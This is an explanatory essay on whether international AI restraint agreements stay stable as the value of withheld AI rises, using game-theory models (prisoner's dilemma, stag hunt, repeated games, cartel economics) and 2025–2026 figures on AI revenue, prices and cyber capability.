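# The Rising Opportunity Cost of AI Restraint and the Stability of Agreements

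## The argument and the games behind it

A state or company practices restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) when it chooses not to develop or use AI that it could. It may pause, slow down or accept a cap. Most people who propose restraint worry that developers will lose control of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task, and that everyone will then die or lose all say over the future. A state or company that holds back alone may fall behind, so the proposals usually call for an agreement, above all between the United States and China.

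Holding back has a price. Economists use "opportunity cost" for the value that a choice gives up, and the opportunity cost of restraint is what a party forgoes by holding back, compared with what it would have had otherwise. It can include medicines, economic growth and military strength. One argument against agreements on AI begins with the thought that this value keeps growing:

1. The value of the AI that parties withhold rises with time.
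2. As it rises, so does each party's gain from defecting, which means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, while the others keep it.
3. Penalties, monitoring and fear of catastrophe do not rise in step.
4. So at some point the gain from defecting outweighs whatever holds a party to its word, and the agreement fails.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, the claim that the deterrents grow more slowly than the prize for cheating. If the prize doubles over ten years, and the expected penalty and the expected harm from a catastrophe double too, a party with no reason to cheat in the first year still has none in the tenth. Premise 2 also needs care, because it sounds like premise 1 but is a separate claim.

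### Three meanings of cost

It helps to separate three quantities that writers on a pause often combine into a single opportunity cost: the benefits all parties lose while everyone holds back (such as cures nobody finds), the private gain from defecting alone, and the loss from being the only one to comply while a rival races ahead.

Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, warns that the cost of stopping is "growing exponentially", and cites the stock market's dependence on AI companies. A commenter replied that it is not obvious how much the cost of a halt is rising. Either way, both sides mostly share this cost. It gives governments a reason not to sign and, if it grows large enough, a reason to end the agreement openly. But a government cannot reduce this cost by cheating secretly, because a secret laboratory does not raise share prices.

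A model from the research organisation RAND pulls the quantities apart. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose a baseline pace or a faster, riskier one. Exactly one of them will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can stand in for human thought on most tasks. The winner receives A and the loser B. At equal speed each has an even chance, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins only with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected catastrophe cost c. Accelerating against a rival that holds back then pays only if

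(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

AGI's value enters the condition only through the gap between what the winner and the loser receive. Adding a trillion dollars to both A and B would raise both countries' expected payoffs but leave the incentive to accelerate unchanged.

The result depends on the assumption that AGI arrives in any case, so that restraint affects only who gets it and how safely. Under a complete ban, a defector gets the AI instead of nothing, so the temptation to defect includes the AI's full value. But the defector has to be able to use the AI to gain that value, and using it may reveal the violation. A country that designs drugs with a forbidden system, for example, must explain where the drugs came from. How far this protects an agreement is open to dispute. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), a sceptic who goes by antra objects that AI, unlike weapons of mass destruction,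 brings power and benefits even in covert use. That seems right for code-breaking or military planning, but much less so for consumer products.

The temptation can also grow without any increase in what the two sides jointly give up. A weapon that both sides own and neither dares to use adds nothing to their joint wealth. They lose nothing by giving it up together, but either side may gain a great deal from being the only one to own it.

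### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces the situation to four payoffs.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **A party holds back** | C (mutual restraint) | S (holding back alone) |
| **A party races** | T (defecting alone) | R (mutual race) |

The temptation is T minus C. The gain from cooperation is C minus R. (Textbooks use other letters, with R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection.)

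In a prisoner's dilemma, T > C > R > S. Each side does better by racing, whether the other side holds back (T > C) or races (R > S). Both therefore race and get R, although both would prefer C. A promise alone does not help, because each side gains by breaking it. For restraint to hold, something has to change the payoffs, or the parties have to expect many further rounds.

In a stag hunt, C beats T, while R still beats S. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026) think AI competition between the United States and China has this form. Each side does best by holding back if the other holds back and by racing if the other races, so there are two equilibria, or outcomes from which neither side gains by moving on its own. An agreement to hold back can survive without punishment, but it requires assurance.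 Wagman (2026) observes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that something constrains the other too.

### Which game describes AI

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, place the race to superintelligence among the stag hunts, under the name "trust dilemma". They grant advocates of racing their assumptions: the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. Then they ask what follows. A rival that sees such an advantage coming has reason to attack the data centres before the project finishes. A system that can overwhelm every army is also the worst thing to lose control of, and the speed it takes to leave everyone behind leaves little time to develop controls. Should the project succeed anyway, the few people in charge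 of it hold power over their own country as well. Racing alone is therefore worth little, even against a rival who stands still. Their illustrative payoffs are C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order plain.)

Two years later, Martin and Kelly (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online journal Just Security. They argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, is the rational choice for each country. The companion piece, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, goes further, claiming that a country that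 seriously understood the danger would have no incentive to rush ahead.

All of this depends on T staying small, which critics dispute. T may be enormous if the winner can control its AI and wins before the rival can respond. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post that rejects this conclusion, quotes two people who hold it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence looks extremely unstable because "breakout", a defection that succeeds before the other side can respond, is too easy. Hunter Ash argues that a country under nuclear attack can still fire back, but a country that learns of a rival's working superintelligence cannot respond by starting to build its own. He concludes that deterrence fails unless a state puts the chance of catastrophe well above 50 percent.

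A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a different argument, that ignoring the risk of extinction is rational because the whole world shares it while the winner alone enjoys supremacy. This does not follow, because sharing a risk does not always make each country's loss smaller. A country that pollutes bears only a small part of the damage to the climate, but a country whose runaway AI kills everyone loses its entire population. The danger stops affecting the choice only when the rival is already racing and will impose it anyway. That is a reason to prefer R to S, and it holds in a stag hunt too.

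The two camps also disagree about what a close race means for an agreement. Aschenbrenner thinks it makes any agreement fragile. Goldstein and Salib argued in Lawfare in 2025 that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, since cooperation can preserve the balance of power. Both can be right because they are talking about different payoffs. When rivals are level, neither can count on winning, which lowers R, but a small secret push may be enough to win, which raises T.

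Katzke and Futerman are optimistic only about controlling superintelligence. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because civilian and military uses look alike and AI will spread through the whole economy. They think superintelligence is easier to restrict separately, as long as nobody has built it and no economy depends on it. A treaty limited to superintelligence would leave most existing AI in use, preserving much of the value that a broader ban would withhold.

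### How a rising prize changes the game

The model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* is simple enough to show the change happening. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. A state that builds it and keeps control gains W, at its rival's expense. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability q, everyone loses D. A lone racer therefore expects

T = (1 − q)W − qD,

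against C = 0, and racing alone pays whenever q is below W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent, far from Ash's 50.

A state that puts the risk at 15 percent, with W = 1 and D = 9, has a T of −0.5, so it is in a stag hunt and can keep an agreement out of self-interest. If the prize (W) doubles while the badness of catastrophe (D) stays the same, the threshold rises to 18 percent and T becomes +0.35. The state is now in a prisoner's dilemma, even though its estimate of the risk hasn't changed. If D doubles too, the threshold doesn't change and the state stays in a stag hunt, which illustrates premise 3. The loser's payoff isn't part of the threshold, so fear of falling behind cannot by itself turn one game into the other.

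A falling risk raises T, just as a rising prize does. If a pause gives researchers time to bring q down from 15 to 8 percent, T rises from −0.5 to +0.2 without any growth in W. An agreement that makes AI safer can therefore undermine itself, unless it also includes terms for when the parties may go ahead.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a second set of odds in a 2026 essay. The probability of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes alone, 60 percent if the rival builds superintelligence first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If extinction has a value of zero, and restraint leads to a world halfway in value between one your country dominates and one the rival dominates, then rushing alone is the better choice only if you value your own dominance more than nine times as highly as the rival's, as some governments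 may. Carlsmith adds that a leader who does not believe in the danger fits neither game, and may race regardless and refuse even a mutual slowdown.

Agreements become less stable well before the game flips. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is the better choice as long as a state sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is doing the same, which is why they say that verification can be far from perfect. If T rises from 2 to 9 and the other payoffs stay the same, C is still the best outcome, but the state needs to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival is holding back. If T rises to 9.9, it needs to be about 91 percent sure. Monitoring therefore has to provide more certainty as the prize grows, even while both sides would prefer to comply.

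### Who makes the argument

Much of the case appears in forum posts, and its proponents draw opposite lessons from it. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no state can pin down the probability that a rival is secretly defecting, or that the defection will succeed, so a state should choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. The post assigns an astronomically large value to sole possession of superintelligence and only a finite loss, such as sanctions or strikes, to being caught. The regret of having paused therefore far exceeds any other. The post also describes a ratchet in which each step of secret progress makes the next one easier and strengthens the incentive to continue. However, its list of outcomes has no separate entry for a defector losing control of its own AI. Including that outcome makes the worst-case regret of racing vast as well, so the rule no longer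 decides between racing and pausing.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, starts from the same temptation and concludes that the world should pause soon. Human-level AI would be so valuable that industry would fight any halt. It would also make cheating harder to catch, since one person with a strong model might do research that used to take a team of PhDs. But Dickens expects public opinion to shift in favor of a pause, because people who lose their jobs to AI may create enough political will to outweigh the money at stake. If so, at least one of the forces in premise 3 would rise with the value of AI, perhaps faster.

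Carlsmith favours restraint in principle but doubts it is feasible between rivals. He accepts that it "isn't costless", because each year of delay exposes people to a background risk of death of about 0.75 percent, and civilisation to perhaps a 0.1 percent risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics. A safe superintelligence might remove both risks. He calculates that delay is still worth it if each year cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is quite achievable for years, though maybe not for decades. The calculation covers the risks everyone shares, and doesn't address whether anyone would cheat.

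His doubts about cheating are mainly about algorithms. Inspectors can look for chips and data centres, but research into better methods leaves far fewer traces. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress, though automated research might speed it up. Here too the agreement weakens with time, but this time because breakout takes less and less computing power. That would happen even if the prize never grew.

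Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of compliance for at least a few years. The sceptic antra expects limits on training to last three to four years at most, but gives no calculation for this figure. Carlsmith fears that over longer periods the race will resume within the agreement, because states that cannot check each other's algorithmic research will each expect the others to continue and will continue themselves, perhaps in secret.

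## How fast the value of withheld AI is rising

The argument's first premise, that the value of withheld AI rises over time, is the easiest to check against data. Nobody can observe the value of AI that does not exist, so the evidence has to come from AI that companies build and sell. The value of that AI has risen very quickly since 2025, though revenue growth slowed in the second half of 2026.

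### Revenue, investment and prices

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had to publish its accounts in autumn 2026 to list its shares. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue from July to September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Most of this money came from customers who pay by the amount of AI they use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). But growth over the previous quarter slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and the increase in dollars fell from nearly $7 billion to $5.4 billion.

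OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the US$10 billion figure to a person familiar with the matter. Growth seems to have stalled since then. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's expectations. Adding its revenue to Anthropic's would be misleading, because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share in some of those channels (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*).

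Revenue is a rough measure of value. It excludes what customers gain beyond the price they pay, which could be a lot. It also doesn't account for costs, which are very large. OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter, $10.9 billion, was larger than its revenue, and Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million. A company deciding whether to break an agreement cares about profit, and frontier AI has so far produced little or none.

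The companies are spending because they expect this to change. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, cites a projection that AI investment in the United States could reach 2.5 percent of gross domestic product in 2027. These figures reflect what investors expect from AI, and investors may be wrong. That hardly matters for the stability of an agreement, since a party tempted to defect also acts on what it expects to gain.

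The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year over five years. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

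The exact rate is uncertain. The detailed data, from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), cover only five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates of the fall in price, which range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investor subsidies account for part of the fall. OpenAI's accounts make that plausible, but a subsidy can hardly explain a drop of more than 700-fold in a year and a half.

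Falling prices affect premise 1 in two opposite ways. Cheaper AI is worth using for more tasks, which raises the total value of AI in use. But the first company to reach a new level of ability cannot charge extra for long. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and they suggest that the first company's premium lasts only until competitors catch up.

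### Cyber capability

Hacking is the area where outsiders can best measure AI's military value. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a clear improvement over earlier models, mostly in simulated multi-step attacks.

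AISI also tracks the longest cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80 percent of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend.

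Epoch AI's independent review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), was more mixed. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and looked separately at two skills. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known software weaknesses (90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months), but its advantage at finding new ones was unclear. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

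Governments, researchers and companies describe the stakes in urgent terms. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'Act now'* that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away and called for a response from the whole of society. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, urges policymakers to treat the trend as a national security risk. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls AI models "tools of global and national strategic consequence" and thinks the strongest may soon look more like nuclear materials than like aircraft.

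The advantage in a conflict comes from the gap between the two sides, so none of this yet shows that the temptation to defect is growing. But faster progress widens the gap that a given head start produces. IAPS cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, a seven-month lead lets the leader handle tasks 1.8 times as long as its rival can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the same lead lets the leader handle tasks 2.8 times as long. Task length is a crude measure of power, but the example shows how faster progress can raise T, the payoff from defecting alone, even if the rivals stay the same number of months apart.

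Leads in AI have been short so far. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, trailed the cyber frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* includes the finding that models able to run on a home computer lag the frontier by a year or less, so no company can rely for long on a fixed level of ability. These lags come from a world where everyone keeps building. Under an agreement the other parties stop advancing, so a defector could keep a secret lead for longer, until they notice it.

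Short leads also mean that a country soon suffers the harms of a capability it develops. A government that advances AI hacking ability can expect criminals to have something similar within a year and to use it partly against that country's hospitals and companies. The effect may take time to appear. In October, Stewart (2026) linked in *The Epoch Brief* to data under a title that described cyber incidents as flat since the June release of Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos. If such harms grow as fast as the benefits, the net value of the next model to a country may rise slowly or not at all. These harms are less of a deterrent to a secret programme, because a state that keeps its model hidden and well guarded does not give criminals the capability.

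### Existing value and the next increment

How much value parties give up depends on what the agreement forbids. Under a pause on new frontier models, parties can still use the AI they already have, so they lose only the additional value of better models. A ban on use would also deprive them of the value of existing models. Nearly all the revenue above comes from existing models, so a party to a pause would keep most of it.

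Suppose a country's use of AI is worth $100 billion in the year before an agreement. If development continues, this value doubles every year. If the country stops building more capable models but keeps using the old ones, the value grows by 50% each year, as prices fall and more firms learn how to use the models. These growth rates are invented, but they show how much the two costs can differ.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
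|---|---|---|---|
| Value if development continues | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Value under a pause on new models | 150 | 225 | 338 |
| **Cost of the pause** | 50 | 175 | 462 |
| **Cost of a ban on use** | 200 | 400 | 800 |

In the first year the ban costs four times as much as the pause. By the third year it costs only 1.7 times as much, because the cost of the pause starts low and climbs faster. The pause is much cheaper than the ban, but premise 1 still applies to it. How fast the cost of the pause rises depends on how much value each new generation of models adds. If each year's new models add half as much as the previous year's, starting from $50 billion, the pause costs $50 billion, $75 billion and $88 billion in the first three years and never reaches $100 billion, however valuable AI in use becomes.

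Under a pause, parties that comply and parties that cheat both benefit from the growing value of existing AI. C, the payoff from mutual restraint, therefore rises along with T, the payoff from cheating, and the temptation to cheat doesn't change. Under a ban, only T rises, so the temptation grows.

There is fairly good evidence that existing AI would keep gaining value for some time without better models. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues that models have improved faster than companies have put their abilities to use, and that a slower pace would give AI companies time to close the gap. Thompson is unsympathetic to the case for restraint and rejects the fears of doom behind it. The capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, also grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Growth would probably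 be slower under a pause, since companies might cut some of this investment if they expected no better models.

Not every new model adds much, either. According to the report that Forlini relays, OpenAI's revenue was flat partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received. Several early testers disliked the model, one would not recommend it over a rival's for coding, and Google's latest model was gaining market share. But one disappointing launch is weak evidence about the frontier as a whole, since money that OpenAI does not earn may go to Anthropic or Google.

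Another of Epoch AI's findings supports the opposite view. In November 2026 it gave six models, including the two that lead its capability index, real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. This may be why adoption is slow, since people still have to check and fix the work. The next improvement in capability could also be worth far more than the last one, because a model that does 90 percent of a job still needs a person beside it and can replace that person only when it does the whole job. If the next generation can do so in many occupations, the value lost to a pause will jump.

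### What delay costs the world

Two papers estimate what the world as a whole loses by waiting. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should use a technology that makes it richer but may kill everyone. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year for as long as society uses it, and each of those years carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Society can stop whenever it likes, and keeps its gains. One more year of AI adds a share g to consumption, and with probability δ it destroys lives worth v years of consumption each. So society should stop when

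δ × v = g.

With these numbers, that happens when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Jones estimates the ratio at about six for Americans today. The ratio rises as people get richer, because another car or holiday matters less to them but staying alive matters just as much.

The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (a curvature parameter of 1), society uses AI for 40 years, becomes about 55 times richer, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the appeal fades somewhat faster (a parameter of 2), society stops after four or five years, when it is 57 percent richer and has run a risk of about 4 percent. In both cases, further growth becomes less worth the risk as society gets richer, which is the reverse of premise 1. This conclusion is weaker if AI also saves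 lives. When Jones lets AI halve the death rate as well, people accept a one-off extinction risk of roughly a quarter even with a parameter of 2, because extra years of life do not lose their appeal the way extra consumption does.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) attributes nearly all the value of superintelligence to longer lives. Bostrom counts only people now alive and assumes that a superintelligence that goes well would end ageing. People would then die only as often as healthy young adults do today and could expect to live another 1,400 years or so, compared with about 40 now. On these assumptions, building superintelligence lengthens the average life compared with never building it, even if the chance of catastrophe is 97 percent. The choice between building it now and later is much closer, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. For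 many parameter settings, Bostrom recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

How long to wait depends mainly on the starting risk and the speed of safety research. The 40-year figure for remaining life corresponds to a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by 2 points, but 2.5 percent of people die during that year who would have had an 80 percent chance of a very long life without the delay. The gain and the loss almost exactly cancel, so there is no reason to wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research proceeds at the same rate, the best delay is about nine years. If the risk starts at 20 percent but research halves it every year, the best delay is three years.

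The death rate matters almost as much. Carlsmith's estimate of the losses from delay uses a rate of 0.75 percent a year, close to the share of the world's population that dies each year. With that rate, and the 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from zero to about ten years. Counting future generations would lengthen it further, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe but little from a delay.

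By this arithmetic, the yearly loss from waiting grows only slowly. About the same share of people dies each year, but the loss rises as AI becomes safer because those who die miss a better chance of benefiting from it. A year's delay lowers the chance of a very long life by 1.25 percentage points when the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent, and by 2 points when it is 20 percent. A world that uses a pause to make AI safer should therefore expect growing and reasonable pressure to end it. Neither paper includes a rival, though, so they don't show whether anyone would cheat before then.

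### Who bears the cost

An agreement can remain stable despite large losses if they fall on people with no say in whether to break it. Patients are the clearest example. Amodei expects medicine to be the largest humanitarian benefit of AI, but notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory system. At that speed, a drug that AI would have found in 2027 would have reached patients around 2035, and most of those patients do not yet know they will need it. They may support politicians who want to end a pause openly, but they will not develop AI in secret. The approval process also limits how quickly these losses can grow, unless regulators speed it up.

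Customers would miss out on better models and perhaps some of the fall in prices. They too have little influence over defection, except as voters or as employers who lobby.

Investors and the companies they own are closer to the decision. They lose the profits they expected, and falling share prices can put pressure on executives within days. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments would make a long pause especially costly, because the company planned that capacity for a much larger business than today's, and some of the capacity would earn less without better models. However, a company can recover these losses only through sales, which would expose a forbidden model. Commercial losses therefore give companies more reason to lobby against an agreement or stretch its terms than to cheat in secret.

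Restraint would hurt governments in several ways at once, and they are the parties that can defect on a treaty. A sudden fall in AI investment would reduce growth and tax receipts, which could lead a government to withdraw. The prospect of military advantage gives it a motive to cheat in secret, and judging by the cyber tests, that motive has probably strengthened since 2025. But the tests measure what models can do against software, and public data do not show what a state would gain from being the only one with the next model.

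## Repeated games: when growing stakes break cooperation and when they do not

A state that could gain by cheating this year may still do better by complying, because it will face the same choice again next year. If the other side discovers the violation, it will stop restraining itself too, and the state that cheated will lose the agreement's future benefits. Whether that prospect deters cheating depends on the size of the gain, the size of the later loss, and how much the state cares about later years.

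### When the threat is enough

Suppose two states hold back as long as both have always done so, and race for good after any violation. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's worth of a payoff one period later. A state that always complies gets C in every period, worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A state that defects gets T once and R ever after, worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

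δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, the threshold is 0.5. A state that defects gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later period, so it complies if it values all later periods together at least as much as the present one. The threshold doesn't depend on S, the payoff from holding back alone, because a state that cheats on a complying partner never receives it.

A "period" here is the time the other side needs to notice a violation and respond. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition in continuous time, with an annual discount rate and a detection lag. There, T is what a defector gets per year until the other side responds. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 5 percent, the longest lag that still deters cheating is almost 14 years. It falls to about two years if T is 21, and to five months if T is 101.

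The grim trigger overstates the agreement's stability because it assumes the punishment never ends. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a study for the European Commission of how firms keep prices high without an explicit deal, says that a threat works only if it would leave the cheat sufficiently worse off and the others would want to carry it out after the cheating. Racing against a racer meets the second condition at first, because R is better than S. But after a few years of racing, both sides would gain by restoring the agreement, and a would-be cheat can foresee that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threat of a permanent race deters cheating as long as T is at most 21. If everyone expects the race to last only five periods, the limit falls to about 10.

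### Growth in every payoff and growth in one

The effect of rising stakes depends on which payoffs rise.

| Change | T | C | R | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All payoffs double once | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Each payoff rises by 5 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.50 |
| All payoffs grow 20% every period | 5 at first | 3 at first | 1 at first | 0.42 |
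| All payoffs shrink 20% every period | 5 at first | 3 at first | 1 at first | 0.63 |
| Only T doubles | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.78 |

If all payoffs double once and stay doubled, cooperation is no easier or harder to sustain, because the gain from defecting and the later loss both double. Steady growth in all payoffs makes cooperation easier to sustain, because a defector gives up future payoffs that keep growing. Ivaldi and colleagues show for growing markets that growth at rate g has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by 1 + g. For example, a state with a discount factor of 0.45 breaks the agreement when the stakes are constant, but complies when they grow by 20 percent per period, because its effective discount factor rises to 0.54.

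So rising value can make an agreement more secure, which the argument from rising opportunity cost leaves out. During a pause, existing AI can still become more useful, which raises both C and T. If R rises by the same amount, this does not change the agreement's stability, as in the third row.

The argument depends on T growing while C and R stay fixed. If T starts at 5 and rises by 10 percent a period, with a discount factor of 0.9, T is 20.9 after 15 periods and complying is still the better choice. One period later T is 23, above the limit of 21, and the agreement fails. At this discount factor the limit is always 10C − 9R, so a one-point rise in C offsets a ten-point rise in T, and a one-point fall in R offsets a nine-point rise. R may well fall as AI becomes more powerful, since a race with more dangerous systems is a worse outcome. But if R fell from 1 to 0, the agreement would last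 only three periods longer, because T keeps compounding.

R also differs between the parties. A country has less to fear from a resumed race if it expects to win. If the leader's R is 2 and the laggard's is 0, the leader needs a discount factor of 0.67 to comply and the laggard only 0.4. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same problem among firms with unequal costs. The low-cost firm loses least in a price war, so the others have to let it keep a larger share of the market. If they give up too much, they would rather cheat too. An AI agreement between unequal countries would probably need terms that favour the leader.

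### What a foreseen end does

The calculation that gave 15 periods of compliance assumes that states are short-sighted and expect T to stay at its current value. States that look ahead behave quite differently.

In the known last round of a prisoner's dilemma, neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. In the round before, both know that a race will follow whatever they do, so they again have no future cooperation to lose. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and Abraham and colleagues note that racing in every round is the only equilibrium when both sides know how many rounds there will be. The reasoning also holds if the game continues but the temptation to defect becomes too large to deter. If both states know that T will pass 21 in period 16, they expect a race from then on, so they have no reason to comply in period 15 or any earlier period. The rising-cost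 argument is therefore stronger than it first looks when states are far-sighted, because knowing that the agreement will eventually fail stops them from cooperating at all.

That conclusion depends on both sides knowing a date by which the agreement is certain to have failed. Suppose instead that T stays at 5 but in each period has a probability h of jumping permanently to a level so high that nothing can deter defection. Until the jump, complying is at least as good as defecting if δ(1 − h) is at least 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, h can be as high as 44 percent. Two governments could each put the chance of collapse at 20 percent a period, expect the agreement to last about five periods, and still comply until the jump happens.

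Uncertainty about when AI will reach a decisive level therefore helps an agreement. If both governments came to expect superintelligence by the same year, even under the agreement, compliance could break down well before that year. A treaty has the same weakness if it expires on a fixed date and nobody expects it to be renewed.

### Booms and recessions in cartels

Economists worked much of this out by studying firms that collude to keep prices high. A firm that undercuts its rivals takes the whole market until they start a price war, so it too weighs an immediate gain against lost future profits.

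Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, model firms that face fluctuating demand. The firms see each period's demand before they set prices, but can't use it to predict the next period's. They are most tempted to undercut each other during temporary booms, because the firm that undercuts wins an unusually large market while the future profit it puts at risk is the same as always.

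In the 1984 working-paper version of *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner show that a cartel can survive a boom, and that its firms do best to lower their price just enough that they no longer gain by undercutting it. Cooperation breaks down completely only if the firms must choose between the full monopoly price and open competition. An AI treaty with adjustable limits could similarly allow somewhat more capable systems when the temptation to defect is high, though it would give up some safety each time.

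Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let firms anticipate changes in demand. The gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, when they have little future profit to lose. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising, because expected growth supports collusion and expected decline undermines it. This is consistent with Rotemberg and Saloner's result if their booms are brief shocks within longer phases of growth or decline, which is how *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (1997) interprets them.

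AI's value has followed a long upward trend, but this growth supports cooperation less than growth in a cartel's market does. A growing market makes cartel membership more valuable, while growing AI capability mostly raises the value of what the members of an agreement give up. Haltiwanger and Harrington's result carries over only to the growth that complying states share, such as better use of permitted AI or a growing danger that they avoid together. The rest of the growth raises only T. Like a temporary boom, a breakthrough that gives its first user a lead of a few months raises the temptation now without making later cooperation more valuable. On balance, AI looks closer to the case in which T grows alone, with occasional shocks, than to a cartel in a growing market.

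Growth can undermine a cartel by attracting new firms. Ivaldi and colleagues find that growth helps collusion in a model with a fixed number of firms, but they suggest entry as one reason why competition authorities often take the opposite view. In the simplest version of the model, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion is 0.5 with two firms and 0.67 with three. Falling AI prices put any given capability within reach of more countries and companies, so an agreement between two governments may soon need a third. The cost of chips and data centres still keeps most of them out of frontier development.

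### A defection that nobody can punish

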